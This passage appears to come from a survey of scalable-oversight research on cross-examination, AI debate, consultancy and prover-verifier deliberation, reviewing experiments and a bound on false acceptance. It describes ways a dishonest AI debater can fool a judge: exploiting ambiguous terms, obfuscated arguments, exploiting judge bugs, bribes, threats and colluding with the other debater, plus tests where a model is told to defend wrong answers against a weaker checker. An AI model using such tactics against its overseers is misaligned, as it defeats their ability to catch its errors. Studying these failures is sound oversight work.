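In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction, a Sikh guest hands out flyers, and the question is who is giving. The model's explanation mentions that the Jewish guest was giving items and the Sikh guest was giving information, and it concludes that the answer is the Sikh guest. One follow-up question is whether donating items implies giving items, and the expected answer is "yes". Another is whether donating items is giving, and the expected answer is "no". These answers conflict because the first comes from the explanation and the second from the conclusion. A model that answers both questions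 the same way will fail one of them.

Villa and colleagues evaluated only the questions. They used 20 explanations from one model, Flan-UL2, and had three people rate each question. To earn full marks, a question had to be clear, answerable with yes or no, and able to reveal a contradiction, and its expected answer had to be correct. The best version of the system earned full marks on 18 of 40 attempts (45.0%), compared with 23 of 60 (38.3%) for the best method that relied entirely on a language model. A gap this size could easily be due to chance.

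The system looks better if we exclude attempts that produced no question or no expected answer, which a program can easily detect. Of the remaining questions, 64% earned full marks, compared with 41% for the language model alone. However, Villa and colleagues chose the best of many versions after seeing the ratings, so the true advantage is probably smaller. The questions were also worse when the system was asked for more of them. On average, 37.5% earned full marks when it wrote one question per explanation, and 21.7% when it wrote three.

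These ratings do not show how often the questions exposed a contradiction, or how often a contradiction meant the answer was wrong. Villa and colleagues also say that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness, and that some inconsistencies may come from randomness in the model's answers.

Questions taken from the explanation can also miss its errors, as the sorting code shows. The explanation stated that `set` gathers the items, so the system might ask whether `set(xs)` keeps every item and expect "yes", even though `set` drops repeated items. A model that had made the same mistake would answer "yes" and pass. The explanation doesn't mention repeated items, so it wouldn't lead the system to ask about them.

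### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

A claimant can also avoid contradicting itself by being vague. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, encountered such vagueness at OpenAI in debates between people standing in for AI systems. Both debaters understood a physics problem that confused the judge. One argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a worse one by any means available. The aim was for judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

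Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when capable judges spent about an hour on them, because dishonest debaters dodged questions and drew attention away from their weak points. The team therefore focused each round on one disputed claim and limited arguments to 250 characters. Dishonest debaters then began to exploit ambiguous terms.

In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the tub would overflow only if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, which it does not. The debater could use "the iceberg" in either sense to defend whichever step was challenged. The judge could not simply penalise vagueness, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters has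 to be vague too.

Barnes and colleagues responded with a new rule that lets a debater question a copy of the opponent as it was just after making any earlier statement. The copy has no information about what happened later, so it cannot base its answer on which meaning turns out to be convenient. Questions and answers are limited to 200 characters each. The debater can ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

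One practice debate is about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. It argues that there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10, which counts 5 twice. The honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest debater whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5.

- If the copy says no, the only prime in that range is 7. The honest debater attacks the claim that there are two.
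- If the copy says yes, the two ranges overlap. The honest debater attacks the step that adds the two counts together.
- If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge both.
- If the copy refuses to answer, the honest debater can rephrase the question and then quote the evasion.

An ordinary question during the debate would also work here, because a single answer makes the term clear. The copy matters when a term has more meanings than the debaters can settle in the space they have, since the live opponent could then wait and choose a convenient one later. For the sorting code, the claimant would have to say under the rule whether "nothing lost" covers repeated items before seeing `[2, 1, 2]`.

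### What the rule leaves open

Once the meaning of a false claim is pinned down, the honest debater still has to find the false part. If it cannot, the argument is presumed correct under Barnes and colleagues' rules. They recognised that a dishonest debater could exploit this with an obfuscated argument, one too long or confusing for either side to find the flaw. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a later theoretical paper, studies a protocol with the same default. The cross-examiner either accepts each claim or stops the debate to dispute it, and the claimant wins if the cross-examiner never disputes one.

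The rule also depends on the debaters knowing the same things. Barnes and colleagues assume that both are copies of one model, so each can plan its questions by predicting the other's answers. But copies of one model are likely to share its self-consistent mistakes. Judges in these debates may treat anything both sides agree on as true, on the assumption that at least one side is honest, so they would accept a shared mistake.

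Cross-examination can also make an honest debater look dishonest. Language models give somewhat random answers, and the questioner can collect about ten and show the judge only the worst. If an honest model gave a careless answer 5% of the time, ten attempts would produce at least one such answer 40% of the time, and the judge might mistake it for a lie. Requiring the questioner to show all ten answers would remove most of this risk, but the judge would have more to read.

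Training models under the rule may also be unstable. Each debater needs to be consistent with its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move with no secret way to agree on it. They think such a game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two teams use, at least one team would want to change its own.

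There is little evidence that the rule works. Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues had to approximate the rule. One method is to replay the debate whenever an answer surprises the questioner, which requires both sides to act in good faith. Another, which they had not tested, puts the same question to the answering debater's teammate, who has not seen the later exchange. The questioner's teammate then tries to tell the two answers apart, and the questioner wins if the guess is right. A commenter on the write-up pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so a debater who expected to lose would gain by using the challenge without good reason. Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination seems to help in practice, but they do not report how accurate judges were with and without it.

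### How much survival should count

The results from *LM vs LM* give a rough idea of how much surviving cross-examination should raise confidence in a claim. On Natural Questions, the examiner accepted about 80% of GPT-3's true claims and 23% of its false ones, so survival multiplied the odds that a claim was true by about 3.4. On the other three datasets, the factor was between 2.8 and 4.3. A factor of 3.4 raises a 50% probability to about 78%.

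Four independent examinations in a row would raise this to over 99%. But examinations are not independent when a claimant's mistakes are consistent with one another, because the same mistakes will produce the same reassuring answers. A new examiner with different knowledge, or a question about a consequence nobody has checked yet, adds more evidence than another round of similar questions.

A proof would have to rule out every way the claim could be false, including those nobody thought to ask about. Surviving cross-examination shows only that one challenger, asking a limited number of questions, did not find a contradiction. As with the random tests of the sorting code, the strength of this evidence depends on how likely the questions were to expose a false claim.

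## Prover–verifier deliberation with rejection as the default

In *LM vs LM*, a claim stood unless the examiner drew out a contradiction. Prover–verifier deliberation instead rejects a claim unless the challenger accepts the argument for it, which puts the burden of proof on the claimant. In *Trust but Verify* (May 2026), Sedoc, Zhang and Foster tried this with language models in both roles. In September the same three researchers, cited here as Zhang and colleagues, added an acceptance rule with a proven limit on how often false claims are accepted.

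The May experiments were about selective prediction, which means giving an answer only when it is likely to be right and abstaining otherwise.

### The protocol

An exchange about a multiple-choice question goes as follows:

1. The claimant picks an answer. It writes one sentence saying why the answer is right, three to five sub-claims that someone could check separately, and a short paragraph connecting them.
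2. The challenger, usually a smaller model, accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the sub-claim it finds weakest.
3. The claimant replies to the challenge and may change its answer. The challenger then decides again.
4. If the challenger has reached no verdict by its twelfth turn, the protocol rejects the answer.

The system reports an answer as high-confidence only if the challenger accepts it and the claimant has never changed it. Sedoc and colleagues call this outcome "Accept + No Change". They exclude changed answers because a change suggests the claimant was unsure.

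In one published dialogue, the question is how to design a kit that quickly detects a retrovirus, which carries its genes as RNA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right answer, which was to copy the RNA into DNA, sequence the copy, and develop a real-time PCR test. One of its sub-claims was that RNA must be copied into DNA before it can be sequenced. The challenger, Claude Haiku 4.5, objected that modern machines can sequence RNA directly. Sonnet replied that direct sequencing exists but is not the standard method for clinical kits, and Haiku accepted.

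Sonnet had replaced one sub-claim with a weaker one. The rules allow this because only a change of answer counts as a change. The claimant can therefore correct its reasoning without losing, which was difficult in Prakken's game, but its argument can also change a lot and still end in "Accept + No Change". Haiku had nothing to consult about clinical practice either, so it could compare the new sub-claim only with what it already knew.

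The twelve-turn limit sets the default verdict, but it decided few cases. Haiku took 1.7 turns per question on average, so at most about 6% of exchanges could have reached the limit. An exchange takes two model calls with no challenge and four with one challenge. The average was about three, so many exchanges ended before Haiku had asked anything.

In practice, the burden of proof depends mostly on when the challenger is instructed to accept. Under the standard instructions, the challenger was to accept sound and consistent reasoning and not waste challenges on obvious points. Under a stricter version, it had to ask at least one question, challenge by default, and accept only if it was highly confident that the reasoning was airtight.

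### Results on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, written to be hard for non-experts even with web access. In the results below, coverage is the share of questions on which the challenger accepted an unchanged answer, and precision is the share of those accepted answers that were right. In the *LM vs LM* results, precision referred to rejected claims instead. The last two columns come from Zhang and colleagues, who treated the claimant's first answer as the claim.

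| Claimant and challenger | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy on other questions | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, first run | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | not reported | not reported |
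| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, second run | 55% | 93.5% | 51.1% | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 |

High precision does not show that the challenger helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 94.4% of all questions, so a random selection of its answers would have had about 94% precision. A better measure is how much precision exceeds accuracy on the other questions. For the Gemini pair, the difference is 6.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 13.7, so Flash-Lite may have added nothing.

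The gap is 34.8 points for the GPT pair and over 30 for Sonnet and Haiku in both runs. Acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 12 for the GPT pair and by about 4.5 for Sonnet and Haiku in the second run. The estimate of 12 is very uncertain because it depends on only two accepted mistakes.

Sedoc and colleagues think a challenger can catch some mistakes without knowing the subject. A chemistry answer often depends on a chain of steps, and asking how one step follows from the last can expose a wrong sign or ratio. As evidence, they note that every unchanged chemistry answer GPT-5.4-mini accepted was right. But it accepted only 15 of 93, and about 42 of the other 78 were also right. A challenger that accepted only the easiest answers would produce the same figures without finding any flawed steps.

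They also credit persistent questioning for widening the gap from 6.6 to 17.3 points when GPT-5.5-pro replaced Flash-Lite as Gemini's challenger. That run also let the claimant start again after a rejection, up to six attempts in all, so the improvement may not come from the challenger.

### Two results for the same pair

The two runs of Sonnet and Haiku used the same questions and, as described, the same protocol. Sedoc and colleagues use the first run in their abstract and main comparison. Zhang and colleagues report only the second, which also appears in the May paper's appendix among the runs labeled "clean". Neither paper explains why the results differ.

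Haiku accepted 152 unchanged answers in the first run, 24 of them wrong, and 108 in the second, 7 of them wrong. Sonnet's overall accuracy was similar in both runs (76.8% and 74.2%), so the main difference is how readily Haiku accepted answers. The fall from 152 to 108 is more than four standard errors, too large to be explained by randomness in the models' answers. Something in the prompts, the code or the hosted models probably changed between the runs.

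The discrepancy also affects the evidence on strictness. In the first set of runs, stricter instructions cut accepted wrong answers from 24 to 13 and accepted right answers from 128 to 116. In the second set, requiring at least one challenge raised accepted wrong answers from 7 to 9 and cut accepted right answers from 101 to 92. So it is unclear whether pressing the claimant harder makes the accepted answers more reliable or only reduces their number.

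### Comparison with asking eight times

Self-consistency is a simpler way to decide which answers to trust. Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet each question eight times and accepted the answer only if all eight attempts agreed.

| Method, with Sonnet 4.6 answering | Model calls per question | Coverage | Precision | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, eight samples | 8 | 72% | 91.5% | 12 |
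| Deliberation, first run | about 3 | 77% | 84.2% | 24 |
| Deliberation, stricter challenger | about 6 | 65% | 89.9% | 13 |
| Deliberation, second run | not reported | 55% | 93.5% | 7 |
| Three agents seeking consensus | 9 | 95% | 85.7% | 27 |
| Sonnet in both roles, in a single call | 1 | 63% | 83.9% | 20 |

Self-consistency beat the stricter version of deliberation on both coverage and precision. Sedoc and colleagues describe deliberation as comparable to self-consistency at a fraction of the cost. The standard version does cost less, but its first run accepted twice as many wrong answers as self-consistency and slightly fewer right ones. Only the second run was more precise than self-consistency, and it answered far fewer questions.

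Deliberation may be more useful as an addition to self-consistency. On 12 questions, all eight samples agreed on a wrong answer, which is the kind of mistake that Tan and colleagues found hard to detect. The stricter challenger did not accept 8 of these 12 answers. It also did not accept 27 of the 130 right answers that self-consistency accepted, a much smaller share. Both methods accepted the answer on 54% of the questions, and 96.3% of those answers were right.

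Sedoc and colleagues call the three-agent method "multi-agent debate", but it is not debate as defined here. The agents read one another's answers and revised their own over two rounds, and the method accepted an answer if all three agreed. As in the medical discussions that Wang and Yang studied, no agent had to defend an opposing answer and there was no judge. The method's low precision is therefore not evidence about debate between opposing sides.

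It is also unclear how much a separate challenger matters. When Sonnet played both roles in one call, it always accepted its own answer unless the prompt forced it to raise a challenge first. With a forced challenge, precision nearly matched the first run with Haiku, but coverage was lower. Accuracy on the remaining questions was also much higher, which narrowed the gap to 13.6 points. In the second set of runs, however, one labelled "self-play" (presumably Sonnet challenging itself in separate calls) reached 94.4% precision at 63% coverage, both slightly higher than with Haiku.

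### When the challenger lacks knowledge

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level questions from many fields. Sedoc and colleagues used 513 of its multiple-choice questions.

| Claimant and challenger | Accuracy on all questions | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 20.1% | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
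| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.6% | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

The signal reversed with Sonnet and Haiku, where the answers Haiku accepted were right less often than the rest. Haiku accepted 134 of Sonnet's 417 wrong first answers (32.1%) and 24 of the 96 right ones (25.0%). Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate.

Zhang and colleagues treat this as one possible explanation and note that the gap of −7.1 points has a confidence interval from −13.9 to +0.1, so Haiku's verdicts may have been close to uninformative rather than reversed. In either case, Haiku's acceptance would not give a user a reason to trust the answer.

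Rejecting answers by default gives little protection here, because a challenger that doesn't know what to ask may accept the answer anyway. Sedoc and colleagues propose sending rejected answers to a stronger model or a person, though they did not test this. On this exam, their proposal would have missed the 134 wrong answers that Haiku accepted.

They also say that users can tell from the shrinking gap, without knowing the right answers, that the questions are too hard for the challenger. This is wrong because calculating the gap requires knowing which answers are right. Without an answer key, a user could see that Haiku accepted answers less often than it did on GPQA. But a low acceptance rate is not a reliable warning either, since GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 43% of answers on GPQA and those answers were almost always right.

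GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, with a gap of 27.9 points. The improvement came from Gemini accepting more of the right answers, 158 of 215 (73.5%). It also accepted 110 of 298 wrong ones (36.9%), a slightly larger share than Haiku did, so about two in five answers in this "high-confidence" group were wrong.

Results also varied by subject. In mathematics, 76.7% of accepted answers were right, compared with 27.6% of those not accepted. In engineering, accepted answers were right less often than the others (31.2% compared with 55.6%), though there were only 25 engineering questions. The result for Opus and Sonnet is doubtful because Zhang and colleagues could not tell from this pair's records whether answers changed.

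### Defending wrong answers on purpose

In these tests the claimant defended the answer it judged best. Zhang and colleagues also ran two tests on GPQA Diamond in which they gave Sonnet the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one. In the second, they added that the challenger was a smaller model and that Sonnet should keep up a convincing defence. They did not tell Haiku about the manipulation.

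Haiku accepted the wrong answer on 12 of 198 questions (6.1%) in the first test and 18 of 198 (9.1%) in the second. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Both rates are lower than the 14.9% of Sonnet's honest mistakes that Haiku accepted in the second GPQA run. Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models to invent false answers. Comparing Sonnet's deliberate errors with its honest ones is not quite fair, because the honest ones were on questions Sonnet found hard, which Haiku probably found hard too, while the deliberate ones covered the whole set. Still, a low acceptance rate for invented errors does not show that a challenger will catch the errors a model really makes. Results from two prompts also do not show what a model would do if it had learned, through training or practice, which defences work on Haiku.

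### Turning passed checks into a guarantee

Nobody knows how likely Haiku's questions were to expose a mistake, so its acceptance comes with no guarantee. Zhang and colleagues start instead from checks for which this probability has a known limit. The challenger in their theory is a person who checks details supplied by a model. Three numbers determine when the person may accept:

- *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check, assuming the person carries out the check correctly.
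- *c* is the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly.
- *δ* is the highest probability of accepting a false claim that the user will tolerate.

A false claim fails if the person carries out the check correctly and the check exposes the fault, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). The claim therefore passes with probability at most q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q). This bound is for the worst case, in which a false claim always passes if the person makes a mistake in the check.

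The evidence for the claim starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, and any failed check sets it to 0 and rejects the claim. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ. If the person runs out of rounds before then, the protocol rejects the claim. Suppose q = 0.5, c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. Then q̄ = 0.55 and the threshold is 20. Five passed checks bring the evidence only to 19.9, so the claim needs six.

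To see why the limit on false acceptance holds, suppose that the claim is false and the evidence is currently M. After the next check, the evidence is M/q̄ with probability at most q̄, and otherwise 0. Its average is therefore at most q̄ × M/q̄ = M. Since no check can raise the average, it never exceeds the starting value of 1.

Let p be the probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/δ. The review stops there, so these cases alone contribute at least p/δ to the average. Since the average is at most 1, p is at most δ. In the same way, a gambler who starts with one dollar and never gets favourable odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 dollars.

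The proof does not require independent checks or an honest claimant. The claimant can adapt each reply to everything said so far, as long as q̄ remains a valid limit at every step. However, the evidence value is not the probability that the claim is true.

Finding q requires knowing how the claim could be false. In the sorting example, a tester who draws three numbers from 1 to 3 exposes the fault 78% of the time, so two passed tests are enough for δ = 0.05 against that particular fault. Code that failed only on negative numbers would pass every such test, so for the claim that the code works on all lists, q is 1 and no number of passes would add any evidence.

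### A schedule and a matrix product

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the rule with a conference organiser checking a model's claim that a schedule has no conflicts. Before the review, she lists every requirement, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. In each round, she draws a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If a speaker has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the check on those two sessions fails regardless of the model's response.

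Suppose a schedule has ten requirements, one of which is broken, and the organiser never makes a mistake. Each random check misses the problem with probability 0.9, so q = 0.9, c = 1 and q̄ = 0.9. After 28 passed checks, the upper limit on the probability of false acceptance is 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052, still above 0.05. After 29 it is about 0.047, so she can accept.

This is inefficient, because checking each requirement once would take only ten checks and show whether the schedule meets them all. If a false schedule might break only one requirement, random draws with δ = 0.05 need about three times as many checks as there are requirements, however long the list. For 100 requirements and c = 0.9, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the organiser needs 332 random checks.

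If she draws only one question in five at random and uses the rest to follow up suspicions, the number rises to 1,663. The follow-up questions may well expose a conflict sooner, and she still rejects the claim if one fails. But nobody can say in advance how likely they are to expose a conflict, so they don't strengthen the guarantee.

Random checks are worthwhile when a single fault shows up in many of the possible checks. For example, suppose someone claims that matrices A and B multiply to give C. In a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977, the verifier draws a random column *t* of 0s and 1s, then compares A(B*t*) with C*t*. If C is right, the results always match. If an entry of C is wrong, some position in *t* affects the difference between the results. With the other positions fixed, the results can match for at most one of the two possible values in that position, so the test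 exposes the mistake at least half the time, however large the matrices are.

Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with one full multiplication of two 20 × 20 matrices. They give both reviews the same total effort and aim to accept false claims at most 5% of the time and true claims at least 90% of the time.

| Review | Correct execution of each check, at least | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
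|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 0.938 | 0.062 | 0.938 |
| Five random checks | about 0.99 | 0.033 | 0.911 |

A person who did the full multiplication correctly would never pass a wrong product, so the 0.062 for that check comes entirely from human error. Each random check is weaker but easier to carry out, and the error limits multiply, so each added check lowers the combined limit.

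The comparison depends on assumed values for human reliability, which Zhang and colleagues calculate from a formula for effort and mental load. If the full multiplication put half the assumed load on the person, its limits would be 0.034 and 0.966 and it would meet both targets. Apart from the effect of load, the formula gives a person the same reliability whether they spend a fifth of the total effort on a check or all of it, so dividing the effort does not reduce reliability here. The example shows that several small checks can beat one large one, but not that they usually do.

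### More checks lose more true claims

A true claim also has to survive every check, and it can fail one if the model replies inadequately or the person makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if n passes are enough to reach the threshold, a review of n checks accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)ⁿ, where *a* is the lowest probability of an adequate reply.

The schedule with ten requirements needs 29 checks even when every reply is perfect. If the organiser carries out 99% of checks correctly, the chance of accepting a sound schedule is at least 0.99²⁹, or about 75%. The true chance may be higher, because not every mistake causes a false alarm.

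A longer review therefore protects better against false claims but weakens the guarantee that true ones are accepted. Zhang and colleagues call the range of lengths that meets both targets the effective region. For the matrix product, only five random checks meet both, since four leave the limit on false acceptance too high, at 0.065, and six do not guarantee 90% acceptance of true claims. For the schedule with 100 requirements, no length works. With c = 0.9, the guarantee for a true claim is practically zero long before the review reaches the 332 checks needed to meet the target for false claims.

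The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim. If a model can keep submitting revised answers, each false answer has its own chance of being accepted. Over six reviews at δ = 0.05, the probability of accepting at least one could be up to 30%. The May experiments show a similar effect in the second set of runs, where retries after rejection raised coverage from 54.5% to 79.8% but lowered precision from 93.5% to 88.6%.

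### What the experiments leave untested

No people took part in either set of experiments, and the model challengers did not meet the theorem's conditions. Haiku carried out no prescribed checks with a known q, kept no running total of evidence, and could accept before asking anything. Its acceptance rates for wrong answers are therefore not estimates of δ, and the theorem gives no reason to expect similar rates elsewhere.

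Applying the theorem to people would require a value for c that holds after every possible dialogue, including those in which the claimant supplies accurate records in a form that makes mistakes more likely. An average success rate from a user study would not be enough, because a dishonest claimant could steer the person towards the checks that people get wrong most often. Zhang and colleagues propose a study of whether small checks help people at all. It would compare a single review of the whole claim, small checks against fixed evidence, and small checks with evidence supplied on request.

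A different approach doesn't require knowing q or c. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) addresses when to rely on a weak verifier's score and when to use a strong check. The best policies set two thresholds and use the strong check only when the score falls between them. The proposed algorithm limits both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections without assuming anything about the weak verifier's quality. In tests on mathematical reasoning and sequential decisions, it was about as reliable as using the strong check every time, with far fewer strong checks. It still needs a strong check, which for a question from Humanity's Last Exam could mean finding an expert in the subject.

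## Debate and consultancy before human and model judges

Under prover–verifier deliberation, a claim fails unless a challenger accepts the argument for it. In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, by contrast, the judge must name a winner even if neither side has made much of a case. Researchers have mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a lone claimant, so these experiments also provide some evidence about dialogue games.

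### Why lying should lose

If refuting a lie is easier than telling one, a capable opponent is likely to expose a false answer, so a system does better with an answer it can defend honestly. Irving and colleagues claim that, if so, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could and look for whatever the other had left out in every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies where neither debater could do better by changing only its own.

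The argument for debate is about what training would do. After enough debates, a system should have learned to give answers it could defend, so a user could accept an answer without running a debate. The experiments in this section involve no such training. Researchers prompt existing models, or ask people, to argue for an answer, and measure how often judges pick the right one. Debate can't give systems an incentive to be honest unless judges reach good verdicts, but good verdicts alone do not show that training would make debaters honest.

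Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only the few pixels the debaters picked. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four, from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debaters could not misreport the pixels, so this is weak evidence that debate helps judges who have to assess statements.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes several ways the incentive to tell the truth can fail, depending on who is playing. A debater might exploit a "bug" in the human judge, or try bribes and threats, which work as long as the judge believes them. Without zero-sum rewards, the debaters may gain by cooperating at the judge's expense. A much stronger debater may win from the weaker position, and a losing debater may deliberately complicate the argument to make the outcome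 more random.

### Turns and the forced choice

In the 2018 game, the debaters take turns. In several later experiments, debaters write simultaneously, so neither sees the other's statement until the round ends. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose this format in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. Prakken's game has a similar problem under a time limit, since the last speaker's move goes unanswered. Simultaneous rounds treat both sides equally, but neither debater can reply to what the other says in the final round.

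A Scottish jury could for centuries return a verdict of "not proven", but most debate experiments offer the judge nothing like it.

Sam Bowman, a co-author of several debate experiments, described a stricter aim in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. The judge should settle a debate with high confidence only if someone has given a fully satisfactory reason to believe the answer. The judge could remain unconvinced even if one debater were clearer, more cooperative and more thorough than the other.

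Asking judges how confident they are partly achieves this. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hoped that a judge who could express uncertainty would at least avoid being confidently wrong. A verdict given with 55% confidence is close to "not proven". The protocol does not set how much confidence is enough to act on, so somebody must still decide that.

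### Experiments with a hidden text

To test debate, researchers need debaters who know more than the judge. Early experiments created this gap using QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The debaters could read the passage, while the judge saw only their arguments and the quotations they chose.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two debate experiments with human debaters in 2022, one with a single turn per debater and one with two. Neither significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Michael and colleagues had more success with skilled human debaters in 2023, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not help. They took the difference as a good sign because judges did better with the more capable debaters, but warned that mistakes by the dishonest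 debaters might explain some of the judges' success.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) built debaters that used GPT-4-Turbo and picked the best of 16 drafts of each argument. The debates helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. Human judges did better than model judges in every format.

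They also examined why judges went wrong. In consultancy, the most common cause by far was that the judge failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. A judge who sees no contrary evidence cannot know whether none exists or a dishonest consultant is hiding it. In 14% of the cases they analysed, the judge accepted a wrong consultant's answer even though the consultant had offered no plausible evidence. In debate, the opponent has a reason to quote evidence that the other side hides. Most wrong verdicts in debate came from poor arguments by the debater with the right answer, usually because of poorly chosen quotations. Debates were also harder to follow. Judges misread the exchange or missed key evidence in 25% of the debate cases, compared with 11% for consultancy.

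Hiding the text from the judge makes debate look better. A judge who has not read the story learns something from any accurate quotation, so the debaters may be helping mainly by finding passages. But with the sorting code, the judge can already see the line in question and needs help finding the fault.

Kenton and colleagues therefore tested nine sets of questions, only three of which had a hidden text. The others covered areas such as mathematics, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated before four model judges of varying strength. The results depended on the comparison:

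- Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task.
- On questions with a hidden text, debate beat a judge answering alone without the text, but not a judge who had read it.
- On the other questions, debate had little or no advantage over a judge answering alone, even when the judge was weaker than the debaters but not too weak.

Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because they assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They did this to imitate the worst case for training on human feedback, in which people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They also suggest that model judges may have had too little training in judging debates, since developers tune models to answer questions rather than weigh two opposing arguments.

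### Judges who already hold a view

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judges who already had opinions on the subject, using 121 factual claims about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people and selected 34 whose general views matched the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. Each judge marked a claim true or false, went through three rounds of either consultancy with one copy of GPT-4o or debate between two, and then answered again. The models had relevant sources to cite, and judges could question them in both formats. The consultant again argued for an assigned side, which was wrong about half the time.

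Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. After consultancy it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The average for consultancy combines very different cases:

| Consultant's side | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Right | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges switched sides in about 60% of the sessions where the consultant disagreed with them. Consultants who were right corrected three-quarters of the mistaken judges, but those who were wrong talked half of the judges who had been right out of their answer. These figures suggest the opposite of the paper's statement that disagreement from a consultant often triggered resistance.

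Judges with mainstream views were the easiest to mislead. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, those who had started with the right one kept it in only 39.5% of sessions, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, while debate raised it by 6.9. Sceptics gained 7.0 points from debate and 5.0 from consultancy. Their final accuracy was 4.7 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Debate's advantage over consultancy is therefore well supported only for judges whose general views were already in line with the evidence.

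Judges' confidence was also more informative after debate than after consultancy, though not by much in absolute terms. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

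The 896 sessions came from only 68 people, who each judged many claims, so they provide less evidence than 896 independent sessions would. GPT-4o is also far less capable than current models, and better debaters might change how often people judge claims correctly.

### When the model chooses its side

A real assistant normally argues for the answer it thinks is right. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. In *open debate*, one debater chooses an answer and the other must argue against it. Letting the AI choose changes which format looks better, as the figures from Rahman and colleagues show.

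Across the four rows of the table, judges sided with the consultant in about 84% of sessions where it was right and 63% where it was wrong. After debate, they picked the right answer 70% of the time and the false one 30% of the time. The next table is based on the assumption that judges would respond the same way to a model that chose its own answer.

| How often the model chooses the right answer | Judge right after consultancy | Judge right after debate |
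|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 70% |

With a 90% accurate model, consultancy leads by nine points because judges tend to agree with whatever the consultant argues, and the consultant is usually right. The judge adds little, since a user who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time.

How differently the judge treats right and wrong answers matters more for catching mistakes. In these sessions, a judge's agreement multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 1.3 after consultancy and about 2.3 after debate.

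Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested open formats with model judges. In open consultancy, the judge was equally likely to accept the consultant's chosen answer whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge accepted right choices slightly less often but was much better at rejecting wrong ones. They conclude that when a model is trained on a weak judge's verdicts, open debate is less likely than open consultancy to reinforce its mistakes.

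### People and models judging the same subjects

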